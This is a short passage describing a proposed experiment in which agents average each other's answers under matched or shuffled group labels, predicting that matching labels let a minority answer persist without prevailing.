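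Such a test could start every run from the same answers and vary only the group labels. In some runs, agents with the same answer would share a label, and in others the labels would be shuffled. If agents average each other's answers and each group discounts the other's answers by the same amount, labels that match the answers should make a minority answer last longer but not win.
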